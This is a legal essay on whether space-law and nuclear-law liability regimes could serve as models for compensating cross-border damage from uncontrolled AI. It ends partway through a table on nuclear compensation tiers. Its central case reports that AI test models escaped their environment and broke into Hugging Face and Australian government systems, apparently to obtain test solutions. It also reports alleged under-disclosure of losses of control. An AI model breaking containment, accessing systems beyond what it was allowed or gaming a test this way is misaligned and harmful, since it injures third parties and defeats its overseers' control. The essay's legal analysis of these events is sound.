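# Strict state liability in space and nuclear law as a model for damage from uncontrolled AI

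## What it means for a state to pay without fault

International law has two developed systems for compensating the victims of a hazardous technology without asking whether anyone was careless. Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, a state that launches a space object pays for the damage the object does on the ground. Under the 1960 Paris and 1963 Vienna conventions on nuclear energy, the company that runs a nuclear plant pays, with financial backing from the state. Some lawyers and policy researchers propose borrowing from these systems to cover damage by uncontrolled AI, meaning AI systems that act outside the limits their developer or user set and that nobody promptly stops. Most of the proposals concern company liability. Fewer examine whether states should pay as well, or instead, and that question was largely hypothetical until 2026.

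### The Hugging Face incident

In mid-July 2026, two AI models that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing left their confined environment and attacked Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face was the first to disclose the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, describes an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system whose maker the company could not yet name. The intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

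On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that the company says it never meant to release. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks to measure the most they could do. According to OpenAI, all the evidence suggests that the models were trying to get the solutions to the test they were taking.

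The recorded damage is small. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face eventually counted five customer datasets among those the agents had opened. Hugging Face also had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside forensic specialists. OpenAI found that its models had also entered four accounts on other services. Neither company gave a cost in its statement. Whether accessing data without destroying anything would count as damage under the space or nuclear treaties is a separate question.

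Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said on the day of OpenAI's announcement that he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. He said on 31 July that the company would not take legal action for the time being, and two days later that US law needed amending to deal with such incursions, according to AFP's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026).

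The first suit came from an outsider, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit that sued OpenAI in a California court on 29 September. LASST relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It accuses OpenAI of breaking California's statute against unauthorised computer access, and argues that it may sue because it had to divert staff and resources to the incident. It wants an injunction that would bar OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation. It does not ask for damages, and Hugging Face is not a party (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI replied that it had taken a series of actions after a serious incident, but that the lawsuit was "completely without merit".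 Under a recent California law, AB 316, OpenAI cannot escape liability by arguing that its AI caused the harm on its own.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also sued on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed 27. He wants court orders, civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation, restitution of money the company obtained improperly, and the profits from the practices he objects to. An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the suit singles out one company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If both suits succeeded in full, OpenAI would have to change how it works and pay money, but a company whose servers an agent had entered would still bear its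 own losses unless it also sued.

### A victim abroad

Hugging Face could have sued OpenAI in an American court, under American law, with little dispute over jurisdiction. A victim in another country is worse placed. In June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face incident, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said on 24 September that the agent had opened non-public as well as public files, though investigators did not believe it had reached personal information (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) adds a crime-statistics bureau in New South Wales and the health department of Victoria to the list of bodies affected. OpenAI learned of the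 suspected breaches in mid-August and notified Medicare on 10 September, by what Albanese described as an email to a generic government inbox. A foreign victim may therefore have to rely on the company to tell it about a breach.

Albanese then said that an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It also pledged money for cyber defences and a local response task force, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) reports, but no court or treaty had set the amount. None of these steps was a demand on the United States, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Could Australia have made such a demand?

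### Responsibility and liability

International lawyers distinguish state responsibility from state liability, although ordinary English treats the two words as near synonyms and French uses *responsabilité* for both. State responsibility is a state's duty to make amends for breaking an international obligation, for example when its government's hackers shut down a hospital abroad. State liability is a state's duty to pay for damage caused by a lawful activity, for example when a satellite it lawfully launched crashes on a foreign farm.

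The remedies also differ. For a breach, the Permanent Court of International Justice set the classic standard in the Chorzów Factory case of 1928, holding that reparation must as far as possible "wipe out all the consequences of the illegal act". Where nobody broke a rule, the usual promise is "prompt and adequate" compensation, according to *Purposes of, and Approaches to, International Liability*, a chapter on environmental harm. Under that standard, a payment can be less than the full loss, provided it is not arbitrary or grossly disproportionate. The victim may therefore receive less than she would for a breach, but she does not have to prove that the state broke a rule. The case for paying her rests on her innocence, since she should not have to bear the loss from someone else's risky activity.

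Australia cannot rely on liability for now, because no treaty makes states pay for damage from lawful AI development. States are unlikely to accept such a duty without a treaty. Many have opposed strict liability for themselves in other fields, and according to the same chapter, their opposition pushed the law towards private operators, insurance requirements and compensation funds.

State responsibility requires a breach by the state itself. A state acts through its organs, such as ministries, courts and armed forces, so a private company's act is not normally the state's act. International law attributes private conduct to a state only in exceptional cases, such as when a company exercises governmental powers under the law, when it acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or when the state later adopts the company's conduct as its own. The International Law Commission,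 the UN body that codifies international law, listed these cases in 2001. Without this limit, every wrong that a resident of one country did to a resident of another could become a dispute between governments, and states would be responsible for people they have no right to control in the way they control their officials.

In its 1980 ruling on the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran, the International Court of Justice did not treat the militants' initial attack as Iran's act, because nothing showed that they had acted on the state's behalf. The court still found Iran in breach because Iranian authorities had done nothing to protect the embassy. It held that the occupation became Iran's own act once the country's leaders endorsed it.

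Nothing in OpenAI's or Hugging Face's account suggests that an American agency ordered or directed the July test, so the models' conduct counts as private rather than state conduct. The law on private liability also has a gap. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston quoted by AFP, says OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face, but the law currently treats the same act by an AI agent very differently. A claimant seeking to hold the state responsible for the intrusion itself has to connect the agent to the company and then the company to the state.

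That leaves what the state itself did or failed to do, as in Tehran. International law arguably obliges a state to exercise care when it allows companies to develop AI agents on its territory. An article at Just Security, an online forum on law and security, describes this duty of due diligence as covering harm to private companies and individuals in other countries as well as to other states. The breach would then be the American government's failure to supervise, which Australia would have to prove.

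### From fault to absolute liability

Rules on who pays for an accident can be ranked by how strict they are. Under each stricter rule, the victim has less to prove or the defendant has fewer excuses, and the ranking is the same whether the defendant is a person, a company or a state.

Under fault liability, a defendant must pay for harm only if they caused it carelessly or intentionally. A driver who hits a parked car while looking at her phone must pay for the repair. If she was driving carefully and fainted without warning, she generally does not have to.

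Under strict liability, a claimant does not have to prove fault, but the defendant still has some defences. If a defective kettle catches fire and burns a kitchen in the European Union, the manufacturer must pay however careful it was. In most member states, though, the manufacturer escapes liability if it can prove that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The developer of an AI model that does something no model has done before would be tempted to use that defence.

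Absolute liability is the Space Liability Convention's term for its strictest form of liability, which allows very few defences. Few everyday rules go so far, but British law on falling aircraft parts comes close. If a part falls off an airliner and through somebody's roof, the aircraft's owner must pay the householder without proof of negligence. The owner can use the householder's own negligence as a defence, but not a freak storm or a hidden flaw in the metal.

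*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (Axios, 2026) describes a core dispute in the United States over whether AI companies should be strictly liable for damage their agents cause or liable only when at fault. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told AFP that some people want strict liability whenever an agent breaks out and causes damage, while others would ask whether the company was negligent or the accident was unforeseeable. Bonta has described the Hugging Face attack in terms of fault, calling it "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026).

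Fault may become easier to prove as incidents accumulate. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington expects that OpenAI could point to the lack of precedent, but later defendants could not. Proving that a company should have foreseen such an incident "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen", he told AFP. This somewhat weakens the argument for strict liability, at least for accidents that resemble earlier ones, but it doesn't help victims of the first accident of a new kind.

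It also does not solve the problem of evidence, since the company holds most of what would show carelessness. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports California's allegation that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. If that is all an attorney general with subpoena powers can get, a hospital in another country should not expect more.

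### What a prohibition leaves open

Another group of proposals aims to prevent AI systems from escaping human control. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched during the UN General Assembly session that opened in September 2025, urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 to prohibit AI uses and behaviours that are too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. More than 300 prominent figures have signed it. Its examples include a ban on the uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure, though the campaign does not endorse any particular red line. Other proposals address loss of control more directly. Chinese and Western scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 asked that no AI system be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. The Universal Guidelines for AI, published by a coalition of civil-society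 groups in 2018, would require an institution to shut down a system once humans can no longer control it.

A prohibition of this kind does not determine who pays when it fails. Suppose the United States had signed such a treaty, written it into law and inspected OpenAI's laboratory, and the models had still got out. OpenAI might have broken American law. But unless the treaty had obliged the United States to guarantee the result, it would have kept its promise, and Australia would still have no claim against it. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) finds a similar imbalance in the scholarship on responsible AI, which has made progress on identifying and preventing harm but offers much less on compensation and the allocation of liability, especially for harm that crosses borders.

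There are four views on who should pay, and Australia's claim would differ under each. If the state pays, as in space law, Australia would claim against the United States and would have to prove its damage and the cause, but not that anyone was careless. If the operator pays with the state behind it, as in nuclear law, Australia would claim against OpenAI, and American public money would be available once the company's insurance ran out. Most proposals for AI would make the developer alone pay, which works as long as the developer has the money. If the state pays only for a lack of care, Australia would recover from the United States only by showing that American authorities had failed to supervise the testing of dangerous models with reasonable care.

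## The space model, in which the launching state pays without fault

Space law is almost alone in making a state pay for damage from a lawful activity even if no one was careless. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which sets general principles for activity in space, made states "internationally liable" for damage from the objects they launch, but left open whether a victim had to prove fault. After about ten years of negotiation in a UN subcommittee, governments settled this in the *Convention on the International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972), or Space Liability Convention. By 2021, 98 states had ratified it.

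### Who pays

Article II makes a launching state "absolutely liable" for damage that its space object causes on the surface of the earth or to aircraft in flight. The claimant must prove the damage and its cause, but nothing about how the state designed, built or flew the object. *After the Fall* (Schwartz and Berlin, 1982) reports that shortly before the American space station Skylab fell in July 1979, NASA's general counsel said a claimant would only have to show that Skylab had caused the damage. Skylab broke up over the Indian Ocean and dropped tons of debris on the Australian desert. Nobody reported any harm, and Australia made no claim.

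A launching state is one that launches an object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for the launch, so a single satellite can have several. Suppose Norway pays France to launch a satellite from an Italian-owned launch pad in Brazil, and the rocket falls on a village in Peru. Peru can demand full compensation from any of the four. Whichever pays can then recover shares from the others. The four may have agreed beforehand how to split the cost, but that agreement doesn't limit what Peru can claim from any of them.

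French delegates had objected that few countries would lend their territory for launches on these terms. They wanted the host state to pay only when the victim could not hold the state behind the launch liable. Hailbronner replied in *Liability for Damage Caused by Spacecraft* (1970), a study of the draft texts, that victims are safer if every participant is liable. A host can protect itself by asking its partners for an indemnity, as Australia did in a 1964 agreement with Britain and the European launcher organisation ELDO. The wide definition of launching state prevailed, and states still negotiate over their shares of the risk. According to EconoTimes' *UK Publishes Summary of UK-New Zealand Satellite-Servicing Liability Framework* (2026), the UK Space Agency summarised a non-binding arrangement with New Zealand on 4 December 2026. It assigns responsibility when the two countries jointly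 service satellites or remove debris in orbit.

Liability does depend on fault when the damage happens in space. Under Article III, a state whose satellite hits another state's satellite pays only if it, or someone for whom it is responsible, was at fault. If wreckage from the collision then lands on a third country, Article IV makes each of the two states liable for that country's entire loss, regardless of fault. The two states then divide the cost between themselves according to fault, or equally if nobody can establish who was to blame.

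A launching state has one defence against a claim for damage on the ground. Under Article VI, it escapes liability to the extent it can prove that the claimant state, or a person that state represents, caused the damage intentionally or by gross negligence. The victim's ordinary carelessness is not a defence. Neither is a freak storm or, on the article's wording, a third party's hijacking of the satellite. Hungary's draft had excused natural disasters, but its delegate offered to drop the phrase after other states criticised it as vague. A state loses the Article VI defence if its space activity breaks international law. Hailbronner expected this rule to cause trouble because it was far from clear which space activities were lawful.

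Article VII excludes the launching state's own nationals, and foreigners who are taking part in the operation or are near the launch or recovery site at the state's invitation. Delegates expected national law to protect a state's own nationals. In March 2024, for example, a piece of equipment discarded from the International Space Station went through the roof of a house in Naples, Florida, and the family filed a claim with NASA under American law.

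### Why the drafters dropped fault

Delegates agreed on absolute liability for harm on the ground with little argument. According to Hailbronner, many cited the special dangers of spaceflight and the difficulty of proving negligence. A farmer in another country, for example, could hardly find out what had gone wrong in a secret military rocket programme. The idea was also familiar, since the major legal systems already imposed liability without fault for unusually dangerous activities, and the Paris Convention had done the same for nuclear energy.

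Delegates also argued from fairness in the debates that Foster (1973) catalogues in *The Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects*. France's delegate said that the state that benefits from a launch should compensate for damage to a country that had no part in the launch and no influence over it. Sierra Leone's delegate pointed out that liability mattered particularly to countries that launched nothing, because they were the potential victims.

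Hailbronner justifies absolute liability for damage on the ground by arguing that people there cannot protect themselves. States that operate satellites know the risks and can be presumed to have accepted them, so liability for damage in orbit still depends on fault. The United States at first wanted absolute liability everywhere, but found no support. In Foster's example, if a small, cheap satellite had collided with another country's space laboratory under that rule, the satellite's owner would have had to pay for the laboratory and would have received very little for the satellite, whoever had caused the collision.

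Foster also had an economic reservation. In domestic law, a business that is liable without fault usually passes the cost on to the people who benefit from its activity. The whole world was supposed to share the benefits of space exploration, but Foster saw no practical way to spread the losses from space accidents that widely.

### Making a claim

If a falling rocket destroys a person's house, she cannot claim under the convention herself. Her own state has to claim for her through diplomatic channels. If it doesn't, the state where the damage happened may do so, and if neither does, the state where she permanently lives may. She may still sue in the launching state's courts, but while she does, no state can claim under the convention for the same damage. A government ordinarily cannot take up a citizen's injury until she has tried the other country's courts, but Article XI removes that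 requirement.

A state must normally present its claim within a year of the damage or of the identification of the launching state. If it did not know these facts, it has a year from the day it learned them or could reasonably have been expected to. If the full extent of the harm emerges slowly, as with radioactive contamination, the state may revise its figures later.

The convention defines damage as death, injury, and loss of or damage to property, and compensation must restore the victim to the condition that would have existed without it. This is the full reparation that international law normally requires only for breaches. The convention also sets no ceiling on compensation. The United States wanted one, arguing that every other multilateral agreement on liability had a limit. Hailbronner also favored a ceiling, because the fear of financial disaster might keep smaller countries out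 of space. Most delegates disagreed. According to Foster, Iran's delegate argued that a ceiling could make launching states less careful. The British delegate and others rejected the comparison with the nuclear energy agreements because those placed liability on private operators, whereas this convention would place it on states.

If negotiations fail for a year after the claimant has submitted its documents, either side can demand a three-member Claims Commission. Each side appoints one member, and they choose the chair together. If they cannot agree on a chair within four months, they can ask the UN Secretary-General to choose. Neither side can block the commission by refusing to appoint a member, because the chair then decides alone. The decision is binding only if both governments have agreed to that. Otherwise it is a published recommendation that they must consider in good faith.

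Western governments had wanted compulsory settlement by a third party, while the Soviet Union and Hungary would accept neither an arbitration commission nor the International Court of Justice. In *Outer Space, Liability for Damage*, Pedrazzi (2008) considers the settlement of claims the convention's main flaw and points out that no government had ever set up a Claims Commission. Four states, including Canada, abstained when the General Assembly endorsed the convention in November 1971, mainly because they had doubts about the articles on compensation and disputes.

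### Cosmos 954

Cosmos 954, a Soviet surveillance satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, went into orbit on 18 September 1977 and within weeks was behaving abnormally. On 24 January 1978 it re-entered the atmosphere off Canada's west coast, broke up, and scattered radioactive debris over the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. Health Canada's *COSMOS 954* puts the affected area at 124,000 square kilometres, nearly the size of England.

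The Soviet Union had not warned Canada. On the day of the crash, a Canadian official asked the Soviet ambassador for precise information about the reactor. The ambassador answered that any surviving parts might have fallen near the Aleutian Islands, that the reactor was designed to be completely destroyed on re-entry, and that any contamination would be slight and local. Canada repeated its questions in February but got no details of the reactor's construction until 21 March. This account comes from Canada's statement of claim in *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), on the website of Japan's space agency, JAXA.

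Canada turned down a Soviet offer of help with the clean-up and accepted an American one. Schwartz and Berlin found nothing to indicate that Canada had billed the Soviet Union for intelligence work, though they suggest that Moscow may have suspected the searchers of wanting to learn how the satellite worked. The search, Operation Morning Light, lasted until October 1978, with a break for the spring thaw. All but two of the recovered fragments were radioactive, some lethally. By an official Canadian estimate, the teams recovered only about 0.1 per cent of the satellite's power source.

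The operation cost the Canadian government just under C$14 million, but the government claimed only C$6,041,174.70. It left out what it would have spent on staff and equipment anyway, and did not ask for interest or the estimated $3 million in American costs. It presented the claim on 23 January 1979, one day before the anniversary of the crash.

Canada's claim was weakest on the question of damage. The debris had landed in largely empty country, injuring nobody and destroying no buildings. Canada argued that the radioactive debris had damaged property by making the land unfit for use, and that the clean-up had restored the land as far as possible. The legal scholar Haanappel maintained that the convention could "by no stretch of the imagination" cover the cost of preventing damage. Schwartz and Berlin disagree, arguing that if the law expects a state to limit its losses, the state should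 recover what it reasonably spends on doing so. This seems right, since otherwise a government would do better financially to wait until someone was hurt.

Canada also relied on rules outside the convention, arguing that the satellite's intrusion had violated its sovereignty and that absolute liability for highly dangerous activities had become a general principle of international law. Schwartz and Berlin consider the claim for mere trespass extremely weak. They also think the Soviet Union could have argued successfully that only the convention applied, because negotiating detailed rules would be pointless if a party could fall back on vaguer ones.

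Nobody ruled on these arguments. Negotiations began almost a year after the claim and took three sessions in 1980 to reach a settlement. In a protocol of 2 April 1981, the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million "in full and final settlement of all matters" connected with the crash. That was just under half of the claim and about a fifth of what the operation had cost Canada. The protocol contains no admission of liability and does not mention the convention.

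It therefore left open whether clean-up costs count as damage, how much Canada should have received, and whether absolute liability binds states that never joined the convention. In a 1992 resolution, the General Assembly declared that compensation under the convention should cover search, recovery and clean-up, including the cost of help from other countries. The resolution is not binding, but Pedrazzi considers it a very important guide to what the convention means.

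No other claim under the convention is publicly known. The main reason may be that falling debris has done little harm. Schwartz and Berlin quote a newspaper count of at least 45 cases before Skylab in which fragments from one country's rockets or satellites were found in another. The only casualty was a cow in Cuba. Absolute liability probably made Canada's task easier, since the two governments did not need to argue about Soviet engineering. But a single negotiated payment for an accident that hurt nobody is weak evidence of what a state would do if the damage amounted to billions.

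### How the bill reaches private companies

Hailbronner complained in 1970 that the negotiators assumed only states would operate in space, and the convention never mentions private launches. It still covers most of them, because the state whose territory a company launches from is a launching state. Launches by companies from ships on the high seas are a harder case. According to Pedrazzi, some writers think the convention does not cover them, but most would cover them through the Outer Space Treaty.

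Article VI of that treaty makes states internationally responsible for their national activities in space, including those of private companies, which they must authorise and continually supervise. The article was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted to ban private activity in space, and the United States, which wanted to let companies operate freely. On the prevailing interpretation, anything a private company does in space is automatically an act of its state. The claimant does not have to show that the government instructed or controlled the company, which the general rules on state responsibility would require. Pedrazzi has defended a narrower reading, on which a state could escape responsibility by proving that it had properly authorised and supervised the company. If the prevailing view is right, space law has removed the need to connect a company's conduct to its state.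 Connecting OpenAI to the United States would be the hardest step for Australia in a claim over the company's agent.

Governments that are liable for their companies have made sure they can recover what they pay. Under Britain's Outer Space Act 1986, a British company needs a licence to launch or operate a space object. The licence can require third-party insurance, and the company must indemnify the government against claims arising from its activities. This indemnity was unlimited until Parliament amended the act in 2015 so that licences set a maximum. A separate 2018 act now governs launches from British soil.

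A bill that Estonia's cabinet backed on 26 November 2026 would go further than the British arrangement by letting the state recover from a satellite operator any compensation the state had paid abroad, even if the operator had done nothing wrong. Operators would normally need €60 million of insurance for each incident, but could still owe the state whatever the insurer did not cover, according to Teige (2026), in *Satellite Damage Beyond Insurance*. In Britain the taxpayer bears any loss above the maximum, while under the Estonian bill the company would bear it for as long as it was solvent. The difference does not affect foreign victims, because the convention obliges the launching state to pay whether or not it recovers anything from the company.

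### The case for an AI version

Suppose a treaty made a state absolutely liable for damage abroad by uncontrolled AI systems that companies develop on its territory. After the intrusion into the Medicare portal, Australia would have had to prove that OpenAI's agent did it and what it had cost, but not that the company had designed its tests badly or that American officials had supervised them badly. OpenAI has apologised for the breach, so most of the argument would have been about how much the United States owed.

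Not having to prove fault is a considerable advantage, because the developer holds nearly all the evidence of it. Canada asked Moscow about the reactor on the day of the crash and waited two months for details. If Canada had needed to prove that Soviet engineers were careless, it would have had to get the evidence from the Soviet government. Australia would depend on OpenAI in the same way, and it would lack the subpoena powers of California's attorney general.

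A government that has to pay for damage has a reason to supervise the companies that might cause it. If the US government could have had to pay for each of the more than 80 losses of control that California alleges against OpenAI, American officials would probably have wanted to hear about all of them and to see the company's insurance policy. Space law offers some support for this prediction. Pedrazzi interprets national licensing laws as prudent attempts by states to protect themselves from the consequences of a broad reading of their obligations. But the Outer Space Treaty separately requires states to authorise and supervise their companies, so some of those laws might exist even if no state had accepted absolute liability.

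The French delegate's argument about benefits also applies to AI. The United States gains tax revenue and strategic advantage from its AI industry, while an Australian patient has no say in how OpenAI tests its models. Foster's concern about spreading the cost is weaker for AI than it was for space exploration in the 1970s, because an AI developer has paying customers and can raise its prices.

But a treaty modelled on the convention would protect some victims badly. Hugging Face is an American company, so under an equivalent of Article VII it would have no claim against the United States and would have to rely on ordinary American law. Foreign victims would depend on their own governments to bring their claims, and those governments might not want to quarrel with an ally over a modest loss. If the United States disputed the sum, a commission like the one in the convention could only recommend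 that it pay.

The assumption that victims cannot protect themselves is also less true of computer users than of people under a falling satellite. A hospital, for example, can install security updates. Article VI would reduce the hospital's compensation only for gross negligence, so under an AI treaty that copied it, the liable state would pay in full for some losses that the victim could have avoided at little cost. Negotiators could widen the defence, but that would lead to more disputes about fault. They would face a similar choice over claims between AI companies. If one developer's agent entered a foreign developer's servers, the foreign developer would have to prove fault by the logic of Article III, because it knows the risks of the business much as a satellite operator does.

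Tran's more basic objection to public compensation schemes is that taxpayers have no obvious reason to underwrite private technological risk in a field that, unlike vaccination, does not clearly produce public goods. An Estonian-style indemnity would answer much of this objection, because the treasury would lose money only when the company and its insurer could not pay.

Getting states to agree would be the hardest obstacle. When governments negotiated the Space Liability Convention, they were mostly accepting liability for their own rockets. An AI treaty would make them liable for private companies from the start, and the few countries with leading developers would expect to pay far more often than they collected. States would also have to agree on which of them counts as the launching state for software that anyone can copy.

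### Arguments for state liability outside space

In late 2014 hackers destroyed data and thousands of computers at Sony Pictures in California. The US government blamed North Korea, but accused it only of violating "international norms", without naming a law it had broken. In *Duties Owed*, Walton (2017) takes this as a sign of a gap in international law. Many state-sponsored cyber attacks cause expensive damage but are too mild to count as a use of force or an unlawful intervention. Walton argues that the responsible state should have to pay under an existing customary duty to prevent and redress transboundary harm.

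When serious harm crosses a border, the state that caused it owes compensation, even though it has not yet broken international law. If it refuses to pay, it breaches that law, and the injured state may respond with countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be unlawful. Walton sees this delay as useful because it gives governments a chance to settle an accidental harm before anyone retaliates.

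Her main precedent is the Trail Smelter arbitration, in which a tribunal held Canada liable in 1941 for damage to land in Washington State caused by fumes from a smelter in British Columbia. She also cites cases from outside environmental law. In 1968 Switzerland accepted that it owed Liechtenstein compensation after a Swiss artillery unit fired shells across the border by mistake. In 1971 Liberia accepted liability when the Liberian tanker *Juliana* ran aground off Japan.

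If Walton is right, a state may owe compensation for computer damage without any new treaty. But her argument would not have helped Australia in 2026, since it covers attacks that a state sponsors, and nothing suggests that the United States sponsored OpenAI's test. It also requires damage and excludes intrusions that merely extract information, which is roughly what the agent did at Medicare. Her precedents are more promising for AI than her proposal, because a private company ran the smelter at Trail and Liberia took responsibility for a merchant ship. They could support an argument that a state owes compensation for harm caused by an AI company on its territory.

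Lawyers dispute whether the duty exists in this form. Walton acknowledges that Alain Pellet, a leading authority on state responsibility, finds no support in customary law for such liability outside environmental law. Ian Brownlie, another leading authority, called the International Law Commission's attempt to codify it "fundamentally misconceived". Walton also relies on the Corfu Channel case of 1949, in which the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mines in its waters that damaged British warships. But Hailbronner had already noted that lawyers disagreed about whether that judgment rested on fault. Walton also points out that the general rules on state responsibility set no single standard of care, so a court might accept the duty and still ask whether the state had been careless. The victim would then lose the main advantage of the space model.

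Neither Walton's article nor Moradi Karkaj's book on state liability for information-technology hazards proposes a treaty for AI. Other writers have applied space law to AI on narrower subjects. Lee (2024), in *Autonomous Weapons War Crimes and Accountability*, uses the Outer Space Treaty to examine who should be held responsible when an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime. Li, in *Autonomizing Outer Space*, considers how to update the Space Liability Convention for AI aboard spacecraft, where an accident can make the meaning of "launching state" unclear. Tran covers cross-border harm from AI in general, and identifies strict liability and collective compensation funds as principles that might transfer from other fields. Tran deliberately proposes no specific institution because the political and economic barriers to a binding agreement are so high.

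## The nuclear model, in which the operator pays first and the state stands behind it

The Paris and Vienna conventions both impose strict liability on the operator of a nuclear installation rather than on the state. The state where the plant is located, called the installation state, has to pay only if the operator's insurance is missing or too small, and only up to a fixed sum.

Neither convention determines what one state owes another after an accident. Article 16bis of the Paris Convention and Article XVIII of the Vienna Convention leave states' rights and obligations under general international law unchanged. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in *The 1997 Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage*, confirms that the Vienna Convention does not cover claims between states. A government that wanted compensation from the installation state itself would have to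 prove a breach or rely on the disputed customary duty that Walton defends.

### How a victim gets paid

If a badly made pump fails at a French nuclear plant and radioactive dust settles on a farm in Belgium, the farmer has to prove that the incident at the plant caused her loss, but not that anyone was careless. The drafters chose strict liability because nuclear energy is unusually dangerous and negligence is hard to prove in such a complex technology, according to the official commentary in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Paris Convention on Third Party Liability in the Field of Nuclear Energy* (2022). Delegates to the space negotiations gave much the same reasons. The Vienna Convention calls the operator's liability "absolute", which the IAEA explains as strict liability.

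Under an arrangement lawyers call channelling, the farmer can sue only the operator or, where national law allows it, the operator's insurer. She cannot sue the pump maker, although ordinary product liability law might have let her. The operator can recover its losses from the pump maker only if their contract provides for it, and otherwise only from an individual who meant to cause nuclear damage.

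Without channelling, every company that supplied a part would need insurance against the same accident, and insurers could sell only a limited amount of cover. Channelling reserves that cover for the operator. It also spares victims years of lawsuits over whose fault the accident was. The IAEA adds a commercial reason, which is that foreign suppliers of fuel and equipment were reluctant to deliver to European plants if an accident might expose them to unlimited claims, and their governments were worried too.

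The drawback is that a careless supplier pays the victims nothing. According to Tran, Germany and Austria contested the rule during the drafting, and critics object that it puts efficient compensation ahead of justice. The World Nuclear Association's *Liability for Nuclear Damage* reports that India's 2010 liability law instead let operators recover money from their suppliers, until Parliament replaced it in December 2025.

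A public authority designates the operator of each installation in advance, normally the company that holds the licence, and courts must accept that choice. When nuclear material travels between two installations, the sender generally stays liable until the other operator assumes liability under a written contract or, if the contract doesn't address liability, takes charge of the material. Only an operator with a direct economic interest in the material may take over liability. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Liability and Transport* (2023) explains that an operator in a country with low liability could otherwise assume liability just to make the transport cheaper to insure.

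Every operator must carry insurance or other financial security. The insurer must give the authorities at least two months' written notice before cancelling, and the money can go only to victims of a nuclear incident. If the insurance fails, the installation state pays the shortfall. Victims can sue the state for this money. The state cannot plead immunity from the lawsuit, but it can still resist the seizure of its property.

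The original Paris Convention capped an operator's liability at 15 million special drawing rights (SDR), the International Monetary Fund's unit of account, worth about $1.40 each in April 2026. The cap made the risk insurable. It also protected a young industry, and the governments said in the preamble that they did not want to hinder the development of nuclear energy. Under amendments agreed in 2004, each state must instead make its operators liable for at least €700 million per incident, and it may set a higher limit or leave liability unlimited. For a low-risk installation, such as a small research reactor, the state can reduce the operator's share to €70 million, but it must then cover the difference up to €700 million itself.

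Because radiation can cause illness decades after exposure, victims have thirty years to sue over death or injury, and ten years for other losses. National law may also require them to sue within a shorter period, of at least three years, from when they knew or should have known of both the damage and the operator's liability. These limits spare insurers from holding reserves indefinitely. The World Nuclear Association, which represents the industry, still considers the thirty-year period for injuries commercially uninsurable. Where that is true, the installation state has to provide the cover.

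The Belgian farmer would have to sue in France, because only the courts of the country where the incident occurred can hear claims. France must choose a single court for all of them. If courts in several countries made awards from the same limited fund, nobody could divide it fairly. The rule is inconvenient for foreigners, but in return the court may not discriminate by nationality or residence, the farmer's own government may sue on her behalf if she agrees, and the other member states have to enforce the judgment without reopening the case.

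Some victims can claim even though their country never joined the Paris Convention. Its current text covers damage in any state that has no nuclear installations, on the reasoning that such a state creates no nuclear risk for others. A farmer in Ireland could therefore also sue the French operator.

The operator has few defences. Under Article 9 of the Paris Convention, an operator is not liable for an incident directly due to "armed conflict, hostilities, civil war, or insurrection", although Germany and Switzerland have reserved the right to hold their own operators liable even then. Tran is therefore wrong that the convention allows no exemption for events beyond the operator's control, including armed conflict and civil war. Tran is right that natural disasters are not a defence, since the 2004 amendments removed that exemption, and that no convention lists terrorism as one. If national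 law permits, the court may also reduce the compensation of a victim who caused the damage intentionally or through gross negligence.

An AI treaty that copied Article 9 could leave victims without a claim in one of the worst cases. If a hostile government's hackers released a dangerous model during a war, the developer would argue that the damage was directly due to hostilities.

### Who pays for a €2 billion accident

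The Paris Convention provides the first layer of compensation, and the Brussels Supplementary Convention of 1963 adds public money for states that have joined both treaties. Suppose the French accident causes €2 billion of damage, all of it in those states, and French law sets the operator's liability at the minimum of €700 million.

| Part of the loss | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| The first €700 million | The operator, normally through its insurer | €700 million |
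| From €700 million to €1.2 billion | France, from public funds | €500 million |
| From €1.2 billion to €1.5 billion | All the Brussels states together | €300 million |
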